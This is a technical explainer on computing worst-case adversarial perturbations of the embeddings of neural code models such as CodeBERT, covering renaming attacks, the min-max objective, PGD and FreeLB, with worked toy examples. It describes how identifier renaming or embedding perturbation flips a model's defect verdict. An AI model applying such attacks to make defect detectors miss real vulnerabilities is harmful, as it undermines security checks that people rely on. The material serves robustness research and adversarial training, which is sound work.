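# Worst-case adversarial embeddings for code models and how to compute them

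## Code models, embeddings and adversarial examples

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some code models label a function as defective or sound, some find code that matches a description, and large language models write new code. All of them begin by turning each small piece of the program text into a vector, called its embedding. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. A worst-case adversarial embedding is the change to a program's embeddings, within stated limits, that raises the model's error the most while the changed embeddings still represent a program that does the same thing. Developers compute such changes mainly to train models to resist them.

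Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, give a small example of the underlying weakness. Their subject is `av_fft_init`, a seven-line C function from the audio and video library FFmpeg. The function allocates memory for a Fourier transform, tries to initialise it, and frees the memory if the initialisation fails. CodeBERT, a widely used model pre-trained on code and English text, correctly labels the function as defective. An attack then renames the two parameters:

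```
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int mp3, int CPUArchState)
```

The only other line that changes is the one that uses the two parameters. The renamed function does exactly what the original did, including the defect, but CodeBERT's output changes from "Yes" to "No".

Han and colleagues describe the defect as a dangling pointer (a pointer to memory that the program has already freed) that the function may return. This looks like a mistake, because the function cleans up with `av_freep`, which frees the memory and also sets the pointer to NULL, according to *Function av_freep* on Docs.rs. A failed call therefore returns NULL. The FFmpeg developer Nicolas George (2013), in *lavc/avfft*, fixed the same function by making it fill the new memory with zeros, and gave as his reason an invalid free after a failed initialisation. Presumably the initialiser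 was freeing pointers inside the structure that nothing had yet set. The example holds either way, since neither flaw depends on the parameters' names.

### From source text to prediction

Take the fragment `int nbits, int inverse`. A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. CodeBERT's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones into sub-words. Suppose it splits `nbits` into `n` and `bits` (the real split depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary). The fragment then has six tokens, and each token gets one row of numbers from a lookup table:

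| Row | Token | Role | Change an adversary may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int` | keyword | none |
| 2 | `n` | first part of the name `nbits` | first row of the change for `nbits` |
| 3 | `bits` | second part of the name `nbits` | second row of the change for `nbits` |
| 4 | `,` | punctuation | none |
| 5 | `int` | keyword | none |
| 6 | `inverse` | name | the change for `inverse` |

With $n$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, the result is an $n \times d$ matrix $E$. The adversary's perturbation $\delta$ is a matrix of the same shape, and the network receives $E + \delta$ instead of $E$. The last column of the table follows *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022), whose method, SPACE, perturbs only names. In the whole function, `nbits` occurs twice, in the parameter list and in the call to `ff_fft_init`, and both occurrences get the same two rows of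 perturbation. The network also adds a vector for each token's position in the text. An encoder with many layers then processes the matrix, and a final linear layer turns the encoder's output into a probability for each label. Li and colleagues cap $n$ at 512 when they use CodeBERT for defect detection.

Renaming a parameter in the source text replaces some rows of $E$ with other rows from the lookup table. It can also change the number of rows, if the new name splits into more or fewer sub-words than the old one. Adding $\delta$ moves the rows to points that will usually match no entry in the table. Li and colleagues call the result a "virtual" adversarial example because the network can process the matrix, but no program text would produce it.

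### Loss, and the two gradients

Training uses a loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, to measure how wrong a model's prediction is, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to a chosen set of numbers, and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

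Which set of numbers one chooses makes all the difference, as Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, explain. In training, the program stays fixed and the weights move against the gradient, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y)$$

In an attack the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Applied to the embedding matrix, and with the sign reversed because the attacker wants the loss to rise, one step is

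$$E' = E + \eta \, \nabla_E J(\theta, E, y)$$

A toy model shows how a training step differs from an attack on the embedding. Let the input be one token with embedding $v = (1,\ 0.5)$, let the weights be $w = (2,\ -1)$, and let the probability of "defect" be $p = 1/(1+\exp(-w \cdot v))$. Here $w \cdot v = 1.5$, so $p$ is 0.82. If the function really is defective, the loss is 0.20. The gradient with respect to the weights is $(p-1)\,v = (-0.18,\ -0.09)$, and a training step subtracts a multiple of it, which raises $p$. The gradient with respect to the embedding is $(p-1)\,w = (-0.36,\ 0.18)$. An attacker who takes a step of length 1 in that direction moves the embedding to $(0.11,\ 0.95)$. Now $w \cdot v$ is $-0.74$, $p$ drops to 0.32 and the loss rises to 1.13, so the prediction flips with the weights unchanged.

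In this toy model, a single step in the right direction is the best possible step of its length. A real encoder is far from linear, so its gradient describes the loss well only close to the current point. Attackers therefore usually take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

The same calculation does not work on the tokens themselves. A token enters the network as an index into the lookup table, and there are no valid values between entry 412 and entry 413. Yefet and colleagues note that differentiating the loss with respect to such a discrete input gives a gradient of zeros. The embeddings are the first values in the network that can be changed by small amounts. An attacker who needs real source code must still find a way to turn the gradient into an actual name.

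### What a program allows

An attacker on an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see without changing what the picture shows. Prose allows less change, though most readers will accept a synonym or a typo, which a compiler will not. In an example from Han and colleagues, random character edits throughout a function from the emulator QEMU stop it compiling, but consistently renaming its four identifiers (the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and classes) leaves it working.

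Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set three conditions for an adversarial example in code. It must mislead the model, it must obey the syntax of the language, and it must behave exactly as the original program does on every input. An edit that meets the last two is a semantics-preserving change. For renaming, Han and colleagues write the altered program as

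$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + \mathcal{A}(m \odot x)$$

Here $m$ is a mask that is 1 at every identifier token and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's replacement of names. Keywords, operators and punctuation do not change.

The mask is this strict for two reasons. First, editing a keyword or operator can change what the program does, and with it the correct label. If changing `&&` to `||` changes the model's verdict, the new verdict may be right. Second, every occurrence of a name has to change together. If the attack on `av_fft_init` had renamed `nbits` only in the parameter list, the call to `ff_fft_init` three lines below would refer to a variable that no longer exists. Some identifiers must also stay unchanged. Other files call `av_fft_init` by name, so renaming the function in one snippet would break them, but parameters are local and safe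 to rename.

Li and colleagues apply both rules to embeddings, leaving the keyword rows unchanged and giving every occurrence of a name the same perturbation. The argument for this is partly by analogy, because a slightly shifted vector for `int` is not the vector of another keyword, and nobody can compile a matrix to check whether it still behaves the same. One can check whether a change to source code is "semantics-preserving", at least for simple edits, but for embeddings the term describes a restriction on the search. The case for that restriction depends on whether models trained under it do better.

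Besides renaming variables, Yefet and colleagues insert dead code, meaning code that has no effect. In their example, the model code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for a Java method that sorts an array, with a probability of 98.54%. The prediction changed to `contains` (99.97%) when they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, and to `escape` (100%) when they instead declared an unused integer called `upperhexdigits`. These attacks are targeted because the researchers chose both wrong answers in advance; an untargeted attack, like the one on `av_fft_init`, succeeds with any wrong answer. Du and colleagues list further edits, such as swapping `for` and `while` loops or exchanging two independent statements. Yefet and colleagues left reordering out of their attack because proving that it doesn't change the program's behavior takes a deeper analysis.

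### White-box and black-box access

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and abilities. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) treats these assumptions as central to judging real risk. An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Of the twelve published attacks that Du and colleagues tabulate, eight are black-box, three are white-box and one has versions of both kinds.

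The line between white-box and black-box attacks is not sharp. Yefet and colleagues call their attack white-box, but it can use gradients from either the target or a similar model, and an attacker can build a similar model by querying the target and training on its answers. MHM and ALERT are two black-box attacks that researchers often use as tests. MHM proposes new names at random and keeps or rejects them by a sampling rule, while ALERT looks for names that seem natural in context. Both need the classifier's probabilities, which a service that returns only "Yes" or "No" would not provide.

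Applying an embedding perturbation requires more than the usual white-box access, because it involves inserting vectors into the middle of the network. A person who submits source code to someone else's model cannot do that, so the method is mostly useful to the people who train a model and already have this access.

### Tasks, datasets and scores

Most experiments on this subject use four tasks. The dataset sizes below come from Li and colleagues, except for clone detection, where the sizes are for a reduced dataset that the developers of ALERT prepared and Du and colleagues adopted.

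| Task | Input | Output | Dataset | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | one function | defective or not | Devign | 21,000 | 2,700 |
| Clone detection | two pieces of code | same function or not | BigCloneBench | 90,102 | 4,000 |
| Code search | a query in English | the best-matching code | CodeSearchNet (six languages) | 908,224 | 52,561 |
| Code question answering | code and a question | an answer in English | CodeQA (Java and Python) | 151,863 | 19,000 |

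The benchmark collection *CodeXGLUE* (2021) includes the first three datasets and supplies CodeBERT as a baseline, which helps explain why the same model and data recur from paper to paper. Accuracy is the usual score for defect detection, and Han and colleagues also use it for clone detection. Code search uses the mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the right code comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries. For question answering, researchers measure how much the generated answer overlaps with a reference answer.

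In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) collected functions from four C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. A team of security specialists spent about 600 working hours sorting commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not, and the researchers then took each function as it stood before the commit. Their table lists 58,965 functions, 27,652 of them vulnerable, but they released only two of the datasets. Li and colleagues call their defect data "Defects4J", the name of an unrelated collection of Java bugs. However, they cite Zhou and colleagues for the data, and their appendix describes the same four C projects, so their defect results are for Devign. Their 26,400 functions are less than half of the full table, which would fit the partial release.

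These models also do poorly at defect detection. CodeBERT reaches 62.08% accuracy in the experiments of Li and colleagues, while a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would score 53% on the full table of Zhou and colleagues. Han and colleagues measure 96.72% for the same model on clone detection. With so little margin on defects, it is not very surprising that a new variable name can change a prediction.

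Two scores describe how a classifier holds up under attack. Let $N$ be the number of test inputs, $N^+$ the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and $N^-$ the number of those that the attack turns wrong. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{N^-}{N^+}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{N^+ - N^-}{N}$$

Li and colleagues define robust accuracy as ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. GraphCodeBERT, a model related to CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data between variables, has an accuracy of 64.06% on Devign, and the ALERT attack succeeds against it 76.95% of the time. If the attack covered the whole test set, the model's robust accuracy was below 15%.

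Han and colleagues define the success rate differently, as the share of all adversarial examples that the model misclassifies, with one example for each test input. Taken literally, this includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack. But undefended CodeBERT misclassifies 38.14% of the original functions, while the success rate they report for MHM is only 36.12%. Unless the attack corrected some of the model's mistakes, they probably counted only inputs that the model first got right, as Li and colleagues do. Tasks with free-text output have no single correct label, so Du and colleagues count an attack on code summarisation as successful when the generated summary's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, falls to zero. Li and colleagues instead report how far the scores for search and question answering drop.

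Both scores depend on the attack as much as on the model. MHM succeeds against GraphCodeBERT 55.17% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than ALERT does against the same model. A stronger search might find renamings that both attacks miss, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible renaming.

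## Defining the worst case

A definition of the worst case needs only a set of permitted changes and the largest loss that any change in the set can cause. It should not depend on any particular attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave such a definition for image classifiers. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to edits of real programs, and Li and colleagues adapted it to embeddings.

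### The min-max objective

For embeddings, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S(x)} J(\theta,\,E(x)+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $E(x)+\delta$ is the perturbed embedding matrix, as before, here for program $x$.
- $S(x)$ is the perturbation set, which contains every change the adversary may make to that program.
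- The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change causes, given the correct label $y$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over programs and labels drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice it is an average over the training examples.
- The outer minimum is over the weights $\theta$.

Mądry and colleagues describe the inner maximization as attacking a given network and the outer minimization as training a robust one.

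The inner problem holds the weights constant because the aim is to find how badly one particular network can fail. If the search could also change the weights, it could raise the loss by damaging the network. In the toy model from the previous section, with weights $(2,\ -1)$ and embedding $(1,\ 0.5)$, reversing the signs of the weights raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70 without changing the input. That is more than the 1.13 an attacker reaches by moving the embedding a distance of 1, but it does not show which inputs fool the original network.

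The order of the two searches also matters because the adversary chooses $\delta$ after seeing the weights. When a training step changes the weights, the worst perturbation may change too. A developer who computes adversarial examples once and reuses them throughout training is solving an easier problem, because the network is trained only against perturbations chosen for its earlier weights.

A low value of the objective would be a strong result, because it covers every permitted change, not just those an attack tried. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, a worst-case loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means the correct label keeps more than half the probability whatever the adversary does. Losses are never negative, so if the worst-case loss averaged 0.069, the adversary could fool the model on at most about 10% of programs. These conclusions hold only for the true maximum, not for the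 highest value a search happened to find.

### Danskin's theorem

To train the model, a developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. This looks awkward, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives conditions under which one can ignore that indirect effect. One finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient there. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the worst-case loss for one program and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains it, then

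$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\,E+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The toy model is simple enough to check this by hand. Within a distance of 1, the worst move is directly opposite the weight vector, so the worst-case loss is $\ln(1+\exp(-(w\cdot v-\lVert w\rVert)))$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $(-0.07,\ -0.64)$. The attacked embedding is $(0.11,\ 0.95)$, and the ordinary gradient there is the same. Without an attack the gradient was $(-0.18,\ -0.09)$, so adversarial training moves the weights in quite a different direction from ordinary training.

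The theorem requires the perturbation set to be closed and bounded, as a ball is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to be continuous. Many image networks don't meet the second condition because they use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and CodeBERT avoids the problem by using a smooth activation function (GELU).

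The more serious problem is that the theorem requires a true maximizer, and in a deep network the search usually finds only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, though adversarial training seems to work well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the gradient there still helps against an adversary confined to that region. But Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a gradient computed far from the maximum can mislead training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) partly addresses this with a convergence guarantee that holds when a separate criterion ensures that the inner solution is nearly maximal.

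Even at an exact maximizer, stepping against the gradient can raise the worst-case loss if another perturbation is equally bad. Suppose that two perturbations both give a loss of 1, and that the gradients of the loss in two weights are $a=(2,\ 1)$ under the first and $b=(-1,\ 1)$ under the second. A training step $-\eta a$ lowers the loss under the first by $5\eta$ but raises it under the second by $\eta$, so the worst-case loss goes up, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues had claimed in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample of this kind in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

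The full theorem covers ties. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states a version for losses that are convex in the weights, in which the possible slopes of the worst-case loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers. In the example above, one such average is $(0,\ 1)$, and a step against it lowers both losses by $\eta$.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties probably are not. When Mądry and colleagues searched from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found many widely separated maxima with almost the same loss. Latorre and colleagues propose a training method that looks for a better direction, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains how to adapt it to text using a finite set of adversarial examples. On the image dataset CIFAR10, the original method gained robustness faster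 early in training. However, Latorre and colleagues report that the usual procedure still does better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

### Three perturbation sets for one function

The objective leaves open what goes into $S(x)$. Consider this C function:

```
int area(int width, int height, int scale) {
    int base = width * height;
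    int total = base * scale;
    return total;
}
```

Suppose each word and symbol is one token, so the function has 31 tokens. It has five local names, and each occurs twice. The name `area` can't change, because other files may call it. CodeBERT represents each token with 768 numbers.

| Perturbation set | What may change | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Real edits (here only renaming) | the five local names | about $3.2\times10^{23}$ assignments |
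| Full ball | all 31 rows, each in its own way | 23,808 numbers |
| Identifier set | one row per local name, copied to both occurrences | 3,840 numbers |

Renaming allows $50{,}265^5$ assignments, since CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens and each of the five names could become any of them. This count is somewhat too high because many tokens are not valid C names. Requiring the five names to differ removes only about 0.02% of the assignments. Trying them all at a million programs per second would take about ten billion years. If the adversary may rename only one variable to a single token, however, the exact worst case can be computed with just 50,265 runs of the model.

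Renaming is only one kind of edit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an adversary that applies a sequence of $k$ transformations from a fixed list of eight and chooses the details, such as the new names. The list includes inserting dead code and wrapping a method's body in a try/catch statement. With $k=5$ there are 32,768 possible sequences, not counting the choice of details. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into choosing which places in the program to change, up to a limit of $k$, and choosing which tokens to put there.

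Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string letter by letter and then accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether there is a string that all the automata in a given set accept. The proof builds a program with one variable per automaton and sets each variable to that automaton's starting state. A single transformation takes a letter and replaces every assigned value with the automaton's next state. If the loss is 1 when all the automata accept and 0 otherwise, then finding the largest loss over long enough sequences of transformations shows whether such a string exists.

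This proof does not show that the renaming problem is intractable, though it may be. The transformation in the proof rewrites the values that a program assigns, so it does not preserve the program's behaviour. The loss is also artificial, and the sequences can be exponentially long. For renaming alone, one run of the model is enough to check the loss of a proposed assignment. Deciding whether some renaming reaches a given loss is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that NP contains no PSPACE-hard problem.

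The full ball replaces the discrete search with a continuous one. It contains every matrix $\delta$ whose Frobenius norm is at most the budget $\epsilon$:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\delta_{pj}^2}\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The adversary may use the whole budget on one token or spread it over all 31, including `int`, `return` and the brackets, and may move the two occurrences of `width` in different directions. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) explains that the budget for prose is meant to keep a perturbation from changing the true label. In code, a safe budget for a keyword or an operator is harder to determine.

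Li and colleagues use the identifier set in SPACE, with one shared perturbation $\delta^i$ for each name $i$. They count function names as identifiers, so they would also perturb `area`, but the table leaves it out so that renaming and the identifier set cover the same names. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) states that perturbing text embeddings has the advantage of requiring no linguistic knowledge. SPACE has a little less of that advantage because it requires knowing which tokens are names.

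Li and colleagues' equation for the full ball limits the size of the whole matrix, while their algorithm for SPACE limits each $\delta^i$ separately. The identifier set is therefore not contained in the full ball with the same $\epsilon$. In `area`, five perturbations of size $\epsilon$, each appearing twice, form a matrix of size $\sqrt{10}\,\epsilon \approx 3.2\,\epsilon$. If Li and colleagues used the same $\epsilon$ for both methods, some of SPACE's advantage in their experiments might come from larger perturbations rather than from respecting the rules of the language.

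### What each search can prove

Gradient ascent, the usual way to search the ball, ends at some permitted perturbation $\hat\delta$. The loss there is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the ball. A wrong prediction at $\hat\delta$ proves that the model is not robust inside the ball, but a correct one does not prove that it is robust, because another permitted perturbation may still fool it.

How close the search comes to the maximum is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues have experimental evidence from image classifiers that this kind of search solves the problem, but they say it doesn't rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses. Li and colleagues incorrectly cite this evidence as a proof. Liang and colleagues ran two standard attacks on 88 images from CIFAR10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, and found that the default limit on the number of steps often stopped the search too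 early. Even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps could be too low. Neither Mądry's group nor Liang's tested embeddings of code.

Renaming raises a further problem, because a ball may not contain all the permitted names. Suppose that the toy model's single token is `width`, that the budget is 1, and that the programmer could have written `breadth` or `mp3` instead. The coordinates here are made up:

| Point | Embedding | Distance from `width` | Loss | Prediction |
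|---|---|---|---|---|
| `width` | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.20 | right |
| `breadth` | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | right |
| worst point in the ball | $(0.11,\ 0.95)$ | 1 | 1.13 | wrong |
| `mp3` | $(-0.2,\ 1.4)$ | 1.5 | 1.95 | wrong |

If `breadth` were the only permitted replacement, the maximum loss over the ball would overstate the danger, because the worst point in the ball makes the model err and `breadth` does not. If `mp3` is also permitted, the maximum understates the danger, because `mp3` does more harm than any point within a distance of 1. The maximum is an upper bound on the harm from renaming only if the ball contains every permitted renaming. Here that requires a budget of 1.5, which raises the maximum to 2.00, just above the loss for `mp3`.

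Even then, the loss that gradient ascent finds may be higher or lower than that of the worst renaming, because all we know is that neither exceeds the ball's maximum. Showing that no renaming can fool the model requires an upper bound on the loss over the whole set. Liang and colleagues describe methods that compute such bounds, but these tend to underestimate robust accuracy. Certified radii, which a later section covers, come from proofs of this kind. A search through real names also gives only a lower bound unless it tries every permitted name, but anything it finds is a program that someone could write.

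Some renamings lie outside the ball however large the budget is. If `width` is one token and its new name is two, the embedding matrix gains rows and all later tokens shift position, so no $\delta$ of the original shape can represent the change.

Almost no point in the ball matches a token, so anyone who wants real code has to convert the search result into tokens. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to take the token nearest to the perturbed embedding. In the toy example, the name nearest to the worst point is `breadth`, at a distance of 0.52, but it does not fool the model, while `mp3`, at 0.55, does.

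For prose, researchers have tried sets that follow the real words more closely. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) allows perturbations only in the directions of existing words, although a point partway to a word does not itself represent a word. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that a perturbation set should contain every allowed substitute but otherwise be as small as possible, so it uses the convex hull of the substitutes, the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also uses the hull, and draws random training points from it with control over how far they are from the real words.

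In the toy example, the hull is the line segment from `width` to `mp3`, and its worst point is `mp3` itself. The same construction would work for code with a fixed list of permitted names of equal token length, and the maximum over the hull would be a valid upper bound for that list. If the list were the entire vocabulary, the hull would be so large that the bound would probably be useless.

### Choices to record

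Training against "the worst case within $\epsilon$" can mean quite different things, so anyone who reports it should record five choices.

- Positions: which rows of the matrix may change, and whether they include the rows for function names.
- Sharing: whether every occurrence of a name gets the same perturbation.
- Norm: how to measure size. Mądry and colleagues limit the largest single change to any number, and Li and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. A limit of 0.01 on each of the 3,840 free numbers in `area` allows a Frobenius norm of up to 0.62.
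- Budget: the value of $\epsilon$, ideally with the share of permitted names that lie within it. Liang and colleagues recommend also finding the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction. For `width` in the toy model this is 0.67, so `breadth`, at a distance of 0.5, could not have fooled it.
- Unit: whether the budget applies to each token, each identifier or the whole input.

The unit is easy to overlook. Srikant and colleagues, for instance, describe each variable as one place to change, but in their formula a variable that occurs twice uses up two units of $k$. The same value of $\epsilon$ allows very different amounts of change in `area`:

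| Budget of 1 applies to | Rows that may change | Largest Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| the whole input | all 31 | 1.0 |
| each identifier, with shared perturbations | 10 | 3.2 |
| each token | all 31 | 5.6 |

If someone renames all five variables and each embedding moves by 0.5, the change is within a budget of 1 per identifier. But the norm of the change across the whole matrix is more than 1, so the same renaming exceeds a budget of 1 for the whole input.

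## Computing a perturbation in the embedding space

Once those five choices are made, a short loop around the network's ordinary forward and backward passes computes the perturbation, while the weights stay fixed.

1. Choose the positions. Parse the program, find the names that may change, and record which name and which sub-word each row of the embedding matrix holds.
2. Initialize $\delta$ at zero or at a small random value.
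3. Run the network forward on $E+\delta$ to get the loss, then backward to get $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
4. Normalize $g$ by dividing it by its own length.
5. Add $\eta$ times the normalized gradient to $\delta$.
6. Project: if $\delta$ now lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the loss stops rising, or for a fixed number of rounds $K$.

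One round, with $\Pi$ for the projection, is

$$\delta_t = \Pi\!\left(\delta_{t-1} + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_F}\right)$$

This is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because maximizing the loss is the same as minimizing its negative. When the perturbation set is a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the projection shortens any $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ and keeps its direction.

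Normalizing the gradient keeps the search moving when the gradient is tiny. In the toy model, the gradient with respect to the embedding is $(p-1)\,w$, which is about 1/180 as long at $p=0.999$ as at $p=0.82$. Without step 4, the search would hardly move on the programs that the model classifies most confidently.

### One step by hand

Take the fragment `n * n`, in which the name `n` occurs twice, and suppose that each embedding has two numbers. The backward pass gives a gradient for every row (the values are made up):

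| Row | Token | Embedding | Gradient | Embedding after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n` | $(1.00,\ 0.50)$ | $(0.1,\ 0.3)$ | $(1.24,\ 0.82)$ |
| 2 | `*` | $(0.20,\ 0.90)$ | $(0.4,\ -0.2)$ | $(0.20,\ 0.90)$ |
| 3 | `n` | $(1.00,\ 0.50)$ | $(0.2,\ 0.1)$ | $(1.24,\ 0.82)$ |

The adversary has a single perturbation for `n` and adds it to rows 1 and 3. Changing it affects the loss through both rows, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, $(0.3,\ 0.4)$. Dividing this by its length, 0.5, gives $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, the perturbation becomes $(0.30,\ 0.40)$, which has length 0.5. If the budget is 0.4, the projection multiplies the perturbation by $0.4/0.5$ to give $(0.24,\ 0.32)$. The row for `*` doesn't move, although its gradient is the longest of the three.

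If the loss were linear, this step would raise it by $0.3\times0.24+0.4\times0.32=0.20$. Perturbing the two occurrences separately, each by up to 0.4, would raise it by 0.22, which is only slightly more because the two gradients point in similar directions. If the second gradient were $(-0.1,\ -0.3)$, the gradients would sum to zero, and a small shared perturbation would not raise the loss, but separate perturbations would still raise it by 0.25. The shared version rightly excludes that attack because a consistent renaming cannot move two occurrences of a name in opposite directions.

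In a framework such as PyTorch, the simplest implementation stores each name's perturbation once and uses indexing to copy it to every position where the name occurs. Automatic differentiation then adds up the gradients from those positions without further code.

### The single-step method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings with a single step that goes straight to the edge of the ball:

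$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_E J(\theta,E,y)$$

This is the exact maximizer when the loss is linear over the ball, and an approximation otherwise. Their model was a recurrent network that classified texts such as film reviews. When they computed the gradient for the weights, they treated $\delta$ as a constant, which is valid at a true maximizer by Danskin's theorem.

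They also normalized the embeddings so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. Without this, the network could make a perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning embeddings with very large norms. On film reviews from IMDB, $\epsilon=5$ worked well. Each embedding had 256 numbers and the average review had 239 words, so the matrix for a whole review had a typical norm of about 247, and $\epsilon$ was about 2% of that. The same $\epsilon$ would be quite different relative to the embeddings in a model such as CodeBERT, where they aren't normalized this way.

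Miyato and colleagues also trained with random noise of a similar size instead of the computed perturbation, and every adversarial version did better than every random one. They explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For the function `area` from the previous section, which has 3,840 free numbers, the typical cosine between the two vectors is about 0.016. Random noise would therefore change the loss about 1.6% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it would lower the loss.

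A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no correct label. (The name is unrelated to the "virtual" adversarial examples of Li and colleagues.) It searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's own output probabilities. That change has its minimum, zero, at $\delta=0$, so the gradient there is also zero and the search has to start from a small random vector. The method could be useful for code, since most public code has no defect labels.

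Whether one step is enough depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets on images, the loss is often close enough to linear that a single step lands near the points PGD finds. For larger budgets, networks trained against a single-step attack resisted that attack but had no robustness against PGD.

### Several steps, and FreeLB

PGD instead takes several shorter steps, whose combined length should be enough to reach the boundary of the ball. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST's digit images, and 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8 on CIFAR10. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, so both searches could have reached the boundary with steps to spare.

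In adversarial training, PGD wastes something at every step. To compute the gradient for the embeddings, the backward pass has to go through the whole network, and it can produce the gradients for the weights on the way at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training ignores those until the search is over. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB* (short for "free large-batch"), keep them. In each of $K$ rounds their algorithm

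- runs one forward and one backward pass at the current perturbation,
- adds $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total,
- uses the perturbation gradient from the same pass to take one PGD step.

After the last round, it updates the weights once with the total. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights in every round, with the drawback that each perturbation comes from a gradient for weights that have since changed.

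FreeLB therefore trains on an average over the search path:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} J(\theta,\,E+\delta_t,\,y)\right]$$

Zhu and colleagues write each term as a maximum over a region that grows with $t$, but the algorithm uses only the points its search has reached. Danskin's theorem concerns the gradient at the worst point, and here the worst point found so far supplies only one of $K$ terms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the variety of points may help a model generalize, because it learns to ignore perturbations of several sizes.

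The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$. The last round computes $\delta_K$ but never runs the network on it, so $K$ rounds give $K-1$ useful steps. FreeLB makes up for this by starting from a random matrix. Each entry is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, divided by the square root of the number of entries. The matrix therefore has a norm of about $\epsilon/\sqrt3\approx0.58\,\epsilon$, so the search starts more than halfway to the boundary.

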